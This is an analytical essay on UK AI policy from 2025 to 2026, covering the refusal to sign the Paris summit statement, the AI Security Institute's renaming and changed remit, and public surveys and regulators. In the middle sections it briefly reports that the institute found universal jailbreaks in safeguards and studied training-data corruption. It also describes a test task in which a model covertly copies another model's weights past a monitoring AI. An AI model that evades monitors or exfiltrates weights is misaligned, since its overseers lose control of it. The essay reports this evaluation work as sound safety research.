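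Some safety advocates saw the refusal more favourably. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote that it could be interpreted as "willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy", and hoped the UK and the EU might form a bloc committed to managing AI's risks. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said the text's weakness had "led countries not to sign". The columnist Parmy Olson wrote in the Deccan Herald that the UK seemed to have refused for the opposite reason to the United States, and found the British reason more sensible.

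These readings hold only if the government meant roughly what the safety critics did. Their concerns overlapped somewhat, since "national security" can include the risk of AI helping hackers and terrorists, and AISI already tested models for both. Carroll's explanation of the government's worries came from Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, who listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and AI systems that escape control. If ministers had given that list themselves, their objection would have been close to Miotti's.

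Ministers never explained what they meant by "national security". It could have meant espionage or dependence on Chinese technology, which Vance had warned about in Paris. It probably did not refer to military AI, since Digital Watch's version of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) carries a note restricting it to civil uses "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Ministers' explanations did not mention loss of control, the missing Seoul thresholds or the lack of accountability for companies. No safety critic had complained that the text was too weak on "opportunity".

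The government's complaint that the statement was imprecise about global governance was less convincing. The Bletchley Declaration, which the UK was proud of, had been no more precise, and ministers had not yet published their own consultation on frontier AI.

The government also did not publicly propose anything stronger. Kyle said on 10 February that negotiations were continuing, but Transformer found the final statement identical to the draft of 30 January, so any changes British officials sought in the last 12 days were not adopted. Officials may have argued privately for a tougher text, but once the talks had failed they had little reason to keep their proposals secret, and members of the Lords gave ministers several chances to describe them. The government could have published its preferred wording or its own proposals for the Seoul thresholds. It could also have signed the statement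 and explained in a separate note what was missing.

It was therefore reasonable to think the statement too weak and still blame the UK for standing apart without offering an alternative. The two criticisms would conflict only if the UK had to sign or refuse without comment. The government could also have both disliked the text and followed the United States, since it had little reason to annoy a close ally by signing a statement it thought worthless. Herbie Bradley, a former AISI employee, had called the leaked draft "platitudes" and thought signing it would not be in the new American administration's interests. If the US declined, he said, the UK should strongly consider declining too.

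Full Fact's warning about credibility is harder to test, because nobody can know how much influence the UK would have had if it had signed. The UK kept a visible role in international work on AI risk. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the UK had provided the secretariat for the latest International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI's risks, and was funding alignment research with partner countries. That suggests the refusal did not do great damage, although Narayan had an obvious interest in presenting the UK's role favourably.

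The next summit, held in New Delhi that same month, is a better test of the government's reasons. The UK, the United States and more than 80 other countries endorsed the final declaration. In the text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They repeatedly described their initiatives as voluntary and did not mention national security or catastrophic risk. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

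This text was no clearer than the Paris statement on governance and only slightly better on security, the standards ministers had applied to Paris. But it left out "inclusive" and "sustainable", the words American officials had reportedly disliked. That makes the official explanation for the 2025 refusal harder to believe and American influence more plausible. It does not prove that the UK followed the US, because ministers may have decided that a second refusal was not worth the trouble.

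Narayan's evidence to the committee also makes it unlikely that the government shared the safety critics' main objection, at least by 2026. Miotti and Russell had condemned the Paris statement for leaving out long-term risks. Narayan praised Bletchley as a moment of British leadership but said the discussion there had been "very insular" and elite. In New Delhi, he said, governments had talked less about abstract, long-term risks and more about current harms, such as threats to children and violence against women and girls. He called this "a very helpful shift".

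## The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Three days after the UK declined to sign the Paris statement, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute kept its initials and still relied on voluntary access. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its testing was "not a barrier to market access", so he was not offering the power to block releases that the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for.

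The new name did not match the government's own 2023 definition of AI security, which was protecting AI systems from attackers. By that definition, most of what Kyle described in Munich was safety work. Stopping a terrorist from using a chatbot to help design a weapon, for example, mainly protects the public, not the chatbot. Kyle was using "security" to mean national security and protection from crime, which is wider than the old definition of AI security but much narrower than the old definition of AI safety.

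### What ministers announced

The UK technology department explained the change the same day, 14 February 2025, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It said the new name reflected AISI's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office and look for ways to stop abusers using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Ministers had said earlier that month that they would outlaw possessing AI tools optimised for this purpose. AISI would also assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. In Munich, Kyle said he had told AISI to test models from any country, including "open" ones that anyone can download.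 The government would share the results with its allies but not discuss them in public.

Most of the trouble came from the statement that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been part of the institute's remit since 2023, but freedom of speech had not been on its list of subjects for testing, so the ministers' promise to avoid it was odd. They may have been thinking of AISI's interest in disinformation, which some politicians, particularly in the United States, see as a pretext for censorship. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) thought the revised mission was part of a British strategy of falling into line with President Trump.

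The department used the same press release to announce an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it the day before. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore using AI to help people find public services and information. The government would also draw on Anthropic's data about how people use Claude across the economy, and the company would continue its research with AISI.

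The agreement was voluntary and "not legally binding". The department later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. The department was therefore helping to put Claude into public services while its institute tested the model.

### Kyle's claim that the work would not change

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the press release. That claim is hard to reconcile with the sentence on bias. The institute's 2023 founding paper had promised tests for "biased outputs and reasoning" and suggested research on ways to check training data for bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* pointed out that Rishi Sunak had said AISI would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme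 risks.

Kyle said the institute was renamed because the old name had been misleading. He told ITN, in a report by Brooksl, that he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", and cited tests for chemical, biological and radiological dangers as an example.

*Our First Year*, which AISI's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, published in November 2024, gives this some support. They listed tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and "the impacts on society". They said AISI paid particular attention to "the gravest of risks", and they did not mention bias. Bias was probably a small part of the work by the time Kyle excluded it, so his assurance roughly matched what most of the staff did each day, but it was wrong about the remit, which had included bias.

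Ministers also changed their wording over the following ten days. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of the UK's approach to AI. In a written statement to MPs on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said that national security "will continue to be a driving principle". He added that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", and that its work "does not centre on" deciding what counts as bias. Ministers had first presented the policy as a reset, and Kyle was now describing it as existing practice. They may have been responding to criticism, though they did not say so.

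Kyle wrote on the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He returned to the firmer wording that AISI "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", but added that his department was already supporting work on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on assurance. This was a better answer than the press release had given. But the Challenge was meant to help people develop ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and assurance was largely optional for companies. Kyle did not say that anyone in government would take over testing frontier models for bias.

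The department also left loss of control out of the press release. Meyer, who published his article just after midnight in London, before Kyle had spoken, concluded that AISI no longer seemed to be concerned with "AI running amok". In Munich a few hours later, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He also told Onwurah that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Some critics apparently missed this because they judged the new remit by the press release alone.

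### Objections to the narrower remit

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the most detailed case against the change. Mark Say quoted him at length in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Birtwistle accepted that protecting national security was an essential duty and called quick action on criminal misuse "laudable". But he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope, and said this could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He also mentioned inequality, jobs and the environment. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms if AISI was not going to deal with them.

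As evidence, he cited the International AI Safety Report, which treats bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as well-established harms. Kyle had cited the same report in Munich for its warning about models acting without human direction. Both men described the report accurately, and each chose the part that supported his argument.

Birtwistle also made an argument for ministers who cared mainly about growth. He told The Independent that biased systems had already caused scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and that inaction could turn the public against AI. His director, Gaia Marcus, had made a similar argument about trust in January. The Ada Lovelace Institute openly rejected the government's latest decision but still framed its case around AI adoption.

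Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations", three days after his charity had criticised the refusal in Paris. He worried that if the government lost interest in the data used to train AI models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms. His concern was only loosely connected to AISI, because the institute had rarely seen training data.

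AI Now's objection was about defence. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI by the armed forces and security services. She argued that this use itself threatened national security, because hackers can exploit weaknesses in frontier models and an adversary might extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate these risks, but feared that "superficial scrutiny", carried out in the name of security, would allow the systems to be deployed before they were ready. She also wanted the evaluators kept separate from partnerships with industry.

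The government had not said that AISI would approve models for military use. Kyle described the joint work as assessing the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of frontier AI, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Khlaaf inferred the military role, partly from AI companies' recent announcements that they would supply national security agencies. Her point about industry was more concrete, since ministers had used the same press release to announce a partnership with a company whose models AISI tested.

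The Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank that promotes technological innovation, criticised the change from the opposite side. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti called the announcement "a missed opportunity". She wanted to turn the body into an "AI Solutions Institute" that collected the best ways of using AI, and she thought concentrating on a few risks would do less for progress. She agreed with Kyle that AISI had always been concerned mainly with extreme risks such as biological weapons, and so concluded that the renaming achieved little.

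Later commentators tended to treat the renaming and the refusal in Paris as a single event. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, November 2025) described a "sharp turn" away from AI safety, in line with American priorities, and noted that the United States renamed its own institute that June. The UK renamed its institute first, which complicates this account a little. But American politicians had been discussing a similar change since late 2024, when a Republican congressman proposed calling the American body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. British ministers could therefore have seen the direction of American policy before the United States renamed its institute.

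### Groups concerned with catastrophic risk

We found no statement from CLTR, GovAI or ControlAI about the renaming, so the best evidence of how people worried about catastrophic risk saw it comes from the United States.

MacKenzie reports in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies on AI policy, did not mind a new name as long as "the work" continued. Carson argued that safety and security depend on each other.

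The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) was just as relaxed about the wording and told American officials that copying it would be "fine", noting that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. But in English "security" suggests an enemy, and the group noticed that all the risks in the announcement involved somebody doing wrong. The group worried about AI that fails or misbehaves without anyone misusing it, for instance in a power grid or a financial market. It compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane itself.

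This objection would have been serious if AISI had limited itself to misuse. But the group seems to have relied on the press release, and Kyle addressed part of its concern in his speech.

The British groups had less reason to complain than the Ada Lovelace Institute did. Ministers had kept weapons and cyberattacks at the centre of AISI's work, and Kyle had just talked about loss of control in stronger terms than anything in the Paris statement. The groups' silence might mean that they approved or that they preferred to raise doubts with officials privately, but it is weak evidence for either.

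### What AISI did before and after February 2025

AISI published a full account of its plans on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The table compares the subjects in AISI's *Our Research Agenda* with those the government set for the institute when it opened.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
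| Misuse | Cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, disinformation | Cyberattacks, dual-use science, a wide range of other crimes |
| Safeguards | Attacking safeguards and researching improvements | The same, with more on AI agents and openly available models |
| Loss of control | Tests for deception and self-replication | Similar tests, and separate research on control and alignment |
| Effects on society | Manipulation, privacy, trust in institutions | Manipulation, over-reliance on AI, jobs, failures in vital services |
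| Bias | Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Nothing |

Most of the promised work on crime was new. By May, AISI and other parts of government had written a large set of requests for help with crimes, including one on hiding embezzlement from auditors. Researchers gave these requests to a range of models and used another model to grade the replies as refusals, insubstantial help or substantial help. AISI acknowledged that the tests were still basic. They covered only text, allowed one question at a time and measured whether a model was willing to help rather than whether its help would work. AISI still described images of child sexual abuse, which had been prominent in the February announcement, as only "one emerging area we are exploring".

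Ministers kept their promise of more attention to security. AISI's work on cyberattacks was already well established, and it continued to grow. By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated tests and was planning simulated computer networks on which models could attempt a whole attack. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.

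Khlaaf's warning is much harder to check. The research agenda names the defence laboratory as a partner but does not mention approving models for military use, and AISI left out all details of its work on dual-use science. If AISI had carried out superficial checks for the Ministry of Defence, the public would probably not know. This secrecy predated the new name, as Ilott and Leung had said in 2024 that some results were too sensitive to publish.

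AISI's work on safeguards is better evidence of how it treated the companies it depended on. In December 2025, AISI's new director reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse had revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", single methods that work on many different requests. AISI also worked with Anthropic to study how a small amount of corrupted training data can affect a model. AISI was therefore not simply approving its partners' products, but it still relied on their cooperation, so it did not have the independence from industry that Khlaaf had asked for.

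#### Loss of control

Meyer was wrong to conclude that AISI was losing interest in loss of control. On 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming, ministers opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, named alignment and human oversight as two of the main unsolved problems in technical AI safety, still using the word "safety" after the institute had dropped it from its name.

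By May, AISI had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model had to do a legitimate job while copying out another model's weights, the numbers that determine how that model behaves, without a second AI system noticing. One AISI group was studying control, which means preventing harm from an AI system even if its goals are not what people intended. Another worked on how to keep AI honest as it approaches and passes human ability, and wrote openly about superintelligence.

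AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave people reason to take self-replication seriously. Success on its tests of models' ability to copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI had found no evidence of models trying to do this without being told to.

AISI then set up the Alignment Project to fund alignment research, working with its Canadian counterpart, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the project. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that more than 800 teams applied for the first round and that the 60 winners worked in eight countries.

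In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's departing chief scientist, gave an example of the effect on companies. He wrote that no developer had control measures in place when AISI began its research on control, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced systems that monitor what their AI does. He did not claim that AISI was responsible for the change. He also admitted that experts still disagree widely about how plausible loss of control is, which makes it harder to test for than misuse.

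#### Effects on society

AISI also kept monitoring societal risks, although Meyer's claim that it was "no longer keeping an eye on" them was a natural reading of the press release.

The first sign was a set of research grants that AISI announced under its new name in *Strengthening AI resilience*. It chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute would study how AI-generated disinformation could cause disorder during an emergency. Others would look at systems that threaten privacy by working out where a photograph was taken, and at cameras and microphones in wearable devices. One strand included training trade union members in the risks of AI at work.

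These grants are weaker evidence than they look, because AISI had invited applications in October 2024 and planned to make the first awards in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. They show that ministers did not cancel existing work. The research agenda is stronger evidence, since it included a programme on "societal resilience" that AISI described as new for 2025. Its researchers would track how people and businesses were using AI and look for large-scale problems, including threats to jobs and health. They would concentrate on situations where people encounter AI they cannot control or consent to, a concern the Ada Lovelace Institute might also have raised.

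AISI also kept studying manipulation. Its persuasion study in *Science* had more than 76,000 participants, and in April 2026 its researchers wrote about how to stop models flattering users. They were also studying people's emotional attachments to chatbots.

Birtwistle's fear that AISI would concentrate only on national security was therefore overstated. Besides bias, he had named jobs, the environment and inequality. Jobs received more attention than before. The agenda did not include the environment, but neither had the institute's original list for testing. Inequality had no programme of its own.

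The balance of the work did shift towards alignment, though. The 20 grants for wider risks to society cost at most £4 million in total, compared with £27 million for the first round of alignment grants. The comparison is imperfect because the Alignment Project had other funders and the earlier grants were meant as seed money. Even so, people worried about loss of control had more reason to be satisfied with the renamed institute than people worried about privacy, a topic now covered mainly in projects by outside researchers.

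#### Bias

The critics were right about bias. The research agenda contains nothing on it, and none of the 20 grant titles mentions bias or discrimination. Some of the projects on healthcare, law or public services may well touch on unfair treatment, but that is different from a public body testing the leading models for bias, which the government had promised in 2023.

Kyle told the public in February that AISI's work would stay the same, but its leaders later acknowledged a change. Looking back on 2025, Beaumont wrote that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit" and that the new name reflected this.

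## Groups concerned with bias, misinformation and other everyday harms

The Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed public attitudes to AI with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. On 25 March 2025, less than six weeks after ministers renamed AISI and took bias out of its remit, the Ada Lovelace Institute announced that 72% of people in the UK thought laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Its staff repeated that figure all year as they argued for rules on AI in recruitment, benefits and other parts of daily life, areas that the promised law on the most powerful models was not expected to cover.

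### Two surveys of public opinion

The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) ran the first survey between 25 October and 24 November 2024, before the growth plan appeared. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), NatCen invited 5,650 members of a panel it had recruited at random, and 3,513 answered. NatCen included extra people from groups that surveys often miss, such as people on low incomes, and weighted the answers to match the UK population. Many commercial polls rely on people who sign themselves up, so this survey is a better guide to public opinion than most.

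Much of the survey was about eight uses of AI. While 91% of respondents thought facial recognition was beneficial in policing, only 47% thought the same of software that assesses benefit claims, and just 18% had heard of that software before.

The 72% came from a NatCen question about what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI. Respondents could choose several answers. Laws and regulation came first, followed by a way to appeal against an AI's decisions (65%) and information about how it had reached them (61%). In the previous survey, in 2022–23, 62% chose laws and regulation. The institute warned that the two samples differed and that comparisons were only indicative.

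The second survey, in late 2025, had 1,928 respondents and covered only regulation. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, described the results in *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025). This time many questions were statements to agree or disagree with. For example, 89% agreed that AI products should be held back until they are "proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

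| Proposal | November 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws or bans | 72% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation | Almost three-quarters would restrict or ban some uses on ethical or social grounds |
| Independent regulator | 58% thought a regulator should be most responsible for safe use; 58% chose AI companies | 89% thought independent regulation important |
| Power to stop a harmful product | 88% thought it important | 89% supported it |
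| Compulsory safety testing | No comparable result | 82% supported it |

Awkwardly for ministers, a survey indicating that the UK public wants independent AI regulation and an independent regulator came out a day after the technology secretary had in effect dismissed an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future (Hersey, 2025).

### What the polls can and cannot show

The surveys are good evidence that a law on AI would not be unpopular. People surveyed a year apart gave almost the same answer about stopping harmful products, and NatCen found that people of different political views wanted regulation.

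The polls are poor evidence that voters would reward a government for passing an AI law. Neither set of published results shows where people rank AI against hospital waiting lists or the cost of living, or whether it would affect how they vote. Respondents can agree that safety should come before speed without giving anything up, and some people will agree with almost any reasonable statement. Support for an independent regulator also depended heavily on the question. When asked who should be most responsible, 58% chose a regulator and the same share chose the companies, but 89% said independent regulation was important when asked about that directly.

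Comfort is also different from use. In the first survey, 40% of people had already used a chatbot such as ChatGPT without a law in place.

People overstated the 72% finding as they repeated it. The institute's Michael Birtwistle told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that 72% had named regulation as "the number one thing" that would increase their comfort, but they had picked it as one of several things. Later in the same hearing Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, told MPs and peers that 72% wanted more regulation, which was not what NatCen had asked.

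Organisations with other aims have asked different questions. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), a poll of more than 2,000 adults for the Center for Data Innovation, found that people were more likely than not to expect AI to improve their own lives and the economy. Two-thirds also thought it likely to increase unemployment.

The Tony Blair Institute also found that the public distrusted AI, but drew the opposite conclusion about the law. Hersey (2025) reports in *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI* that the institute used its own polling to argue for stronger existing regulators and against an all-encompassing bill. To choose between the two institutes' remedies, ministers needed to know whether the existing regulators could oversee AI effectively.

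### A job applicant rejected by software

Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK regulated AI "only incidentally and not well" (transcript of *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). He said that recruitment, unlike medicine, had no regulator of its own, and neither did large parts of the public sector, such as benefits and tax administration.

A hypothetical applicant has spent five years at home with her children and now applies for an office job. The employer has bought a tool, built on a large language model, that scores CVs. The tool marks down gaps in employment, and she receives a standard rejection within minutes. Women take more career breaks than men to look after children, so the tool may be discriminating against them.

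A person scored by an employer's software may never find out that it made the decision, and the employer may be unable to explain the score. Birtwistle told the committee that bias in a large model spreads to every product built on it, and that the businesses using those products often lack the access or knowledge to check for it. The person could use their rights under data protection law, but a legal analysis commissioned by the Ada Lovelace Institute from AWO, a data rights agency, found that these rights would not adequately protect most people in most cases, and that seeking redress was expensive and unlikely to succeed. Birtwistle added that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had since widened the conditions under which organisations could make automated decisions about people.

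An Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law, supported his case. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said he could not have afforded to go to court without that help, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

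### The government's answer

Ministers repeatedly replied that existing law and regulators already applied to AI. In June 2025 Lord Vallance told the Lords that AI was "not unregulated" (Parallel Parliament). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote in November that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament). In February 2026 he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a company's legal responsibilities were the same whether it used AI or an older statistical method.

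Legally, this is a good answer to the rejected applicant. The Equality Act covers employers, and an employer cannot escape it by blaming the software. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also covers recruitment. William Malcolm, one of its directors, told the committee that safeguards on automated decisions remained central to the 2025 Act and that his office was preparing a code on them. The office was also about to gain the power to demand technical reports on AI systems at the provider's expense. If it used that power on the CV tool, it could help every applicant the tool had scored. Birtwistle's remark that recruitment has no regulator is true only in the sense that it has no specialist regulator.

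The answer is weaker on enforcement. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 regulators had some responsibility for AI and none was dedicated to it. Stephenson said the EHRC's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years. In their reply to the growth plan, ministers had promised to discuss regulators' needs before the 2025 Spending Review, but Stephenson said this did not happen for the EHRC.

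It also does little about the company that built the tool. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a risky system before anyone used it, Narayan pointed to the conditions on automated decisions in the 2025 Act. He said most other regimes checked compliance after release. Three weeks earlier, the EHRC and the Information Commissioner's Office had told the same committee that they could not veto a new AI product. The supplier is best placed to find out whether its software penalises career breaks, and it could check once, before selling to thousands of employers. Under the current system, each employer carries the legal risk for a fault it probably cannot detect.

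A new AI regulator would also have a limited budget and have to choose its cases, so it would not necessarily solve this. Stephenson wanted ministers to fund the existing regulators first, and then look at the gaps. The funding would help with the applicant's claim against the employer, but it would not put a new duty on the supplier.

The state's own use of AI is another problem. Stephenson described how the tax authority had used AI to look for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, she said, the claimants had not left permanently. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned by land from the Republic, and others had never taken their flight. These parents have to deal with the department that made the mistake, and no specialist regulator checks how it uses the software.

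### Full Fact and lawful misinformation

After the Paris summit, the charity Full Fact asked ministers not to leave technology companies to decide how to define and label AI-generated misinformation. A year later, no British regulator was responsible for deciding this.

Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, began his evidence in February 2026 by saying he could not immediately think of a gap in what the three regulators present covered between them. Later in the hearing, the Labour MP Peter Swallow asked about false AI-generated content that causes real-world harm. Breeze replied that Ofcom had no power over such content unless it was criminal or harmful to children, and that he knew of no other British organisation with that power. One relevant crime is foreign interference, but a regulator would need reasonable grounds to connect a post to a foreign state.

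So ministers could not tell Full Fact that existing regulators were already dealing with the problem, but they could say that Parliament had considered it when passing the Act and had deliberately chosen not to regulate lawful content for adults. This is a serious argument, because a body with power over false statements would have to decide what is true in political disputes. It is stronger against a power to remove posts than against a duty to label AI-generated ones, because people could still publish and read labelled posts.

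Breeze also said that some platforms were acting on misinformation because of the European Union's Digital Services Act. British users may therefore get some protection from EU law.

Public concern partly supported Full Fact's position. False information was the most commonly reported harm in the 2024 survey, and 61% of people said they had come across it. But at least a fifth were unsure whether AI had produced what they saw.

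### Duties on developers and a regulator to enforce them

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted legal duties on the companies that build AI as well as on those that use it. Birtwistle told the committee that ministers could start with requirements they would eventually need anyway, such as transparency from the largest companies. He said Parliament could also pass a framework law, as it had for self-driving vehicles, to set up institutions that would write detailed standards later. He wanted liability rules changed to give companies a reason to manage risks after a product went on sale. He thought government could use its own purchasing to demand better systems, and he wanted regulators to have more money and the power to take products off the market.

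He suggested that ministers could hold that last power in reserve, without requiring every company to seek approval first. But the institute had not given up its stronger 2024 proposal for a power to block unsafe releases. In December Parker called for AI to be "safe before sale", which implies checks before release.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights went at least as far in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its report of 14 September 2026. It called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It thought technology companies had far too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers, who were often less able to prevent harm. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the committee's 20 recommendations included a duty of due diligence on developers and a ban on AI that claims to detect people's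 emotions. Birtwistle had criticised that technology in his evidence and said Network Rail and Transport for London had tried it.

Ministers preferred to deal with one harm at a time. Narayan admitted to the committee that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, and said the government was seeking powers to bring them in. It was also creating a specific criminal liability for developers over AI that can make images of child sexual abuse, and consulting on a legal framework for police facial recognition. The government was therefore still working on some everyday harms, but ministers acted fastest where children were at risk or a crime was involved, and treated problems such as biased CV tools as less urgent.

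### Trust, growth and human rights

The Ada Lovelace Institute kept to the argument about trust and adoption that Marcus and Birtwistle had made early in 2025. Octavia Field Reid, another associate director, repeated it in the institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), which announced the first survey. Nuala Polo, who leads its UK policy work, said in TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* that the government was "betting big on AI, but success requires public trust".

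Parker added evidence about organisations that ministers wanted to see adopt AI. She cited research in which most GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to adoption, and wrote that many police forces had held back from newer biometric tools because the law was unclear. Insurers were trying to exclude AI from the cover they sell to companies. This is stronger evidence than the 72% figure that regulation can help growth, because a surgery or police force needs to know who is liable before it buys an AI tool.

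The institute rarely used the language of security. Parker did write that "sovereignty matters", but her evidence was that fewer than a quarter of people disagreed with favouring British AI companies over more powerful foreign products, which does not show that most people agreed.

None of this is clearly a response to the events of early 2025. The institute had already asked what would make people more comfortable with AI in its 2022–23 survey, two years before the growth plan. The plan gave the institute a reason to emphasise adoption, which it did while continuing to ask for binding rules that ministers had not offered.

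Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, made demands similar to the Ada Lovelace Institute's but did not present them as a route to growth. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026), it complained that the state seemed to be adopting AI mainly for economic performance and innovation. With support from Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs, it asked Narayan to regulate public-sector systems on the basis of human rights.

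By autumn 2026 the government, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation. Breese (2026) reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November.

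On 1 December ten campaigners and experts wrote to Burnham to complain that no reply had appeared. Their *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (Open Rights Group, 2026) called for an AI bill with duties on everyone from developers to users, an independent regulator and a ban on systems incompatible with human rights. It also called on the UK to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it had signed in 2024, and to allow no exemptions that would weaken people's rights. The signatories included Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the Public Law Project. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Full Fact did not sign, which does not necessarily mean they disagreed.

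## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and planning for AI emergencies

On 30 September 2025, during the Labour Party's annual conference, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published *Preparing for AI security incidents*. CLTR wanted ministers to plan how they would respond if a dangerous AI system was already in use and something went badly wrong, while the Ada Lovelace Institute was asking for laws to keep unsafe AI products off the market. CLTR's subject suited a government that had spent the year talking about national security.

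The author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, thought ministers would struggle in a crisis because they lacked the right powers. He told TIME that they might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything" when they needed to act within hours. They would rely on laws that Parliament had written 20 or even 50 years earlier with other technologies in mind.

### What CLTR asked for

The report contained 34 proposals, which CLTR hoped ministers would include in their long-delayed AI bill. CLTR modelled the system on Britain's plans for biological threats such as pandemics. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, lists four objectives for the system: anticipation, prevention, preparation and response.

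Anticipation meant giving the government secure access to information about threats from frontier AI, so that officials could assess the risks and plan for particular scenarios. AISI already got some of this information by testing models, but only because companies let it. CLTR called safeguards that depended on voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile".

For prevention, CLTR wanted government and companies to manage known threats in proportion to the risk. This objective was the closest to ordinary regulation, but Shaffer Shane did not expect ministers to regulate individual models the way the European Union does.

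Preparing for AI emergencies meant holding regular exercises with the leading AI companies. These can expose mundane but serious problems, such as no one in Whitehall knowing whom to call at a company over a weekend.

The response proposals would need the strongest legal powers. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the government. In an emergency, ministers could demand information from a company, tell it what to do and, if necessary, restrict access to its models.

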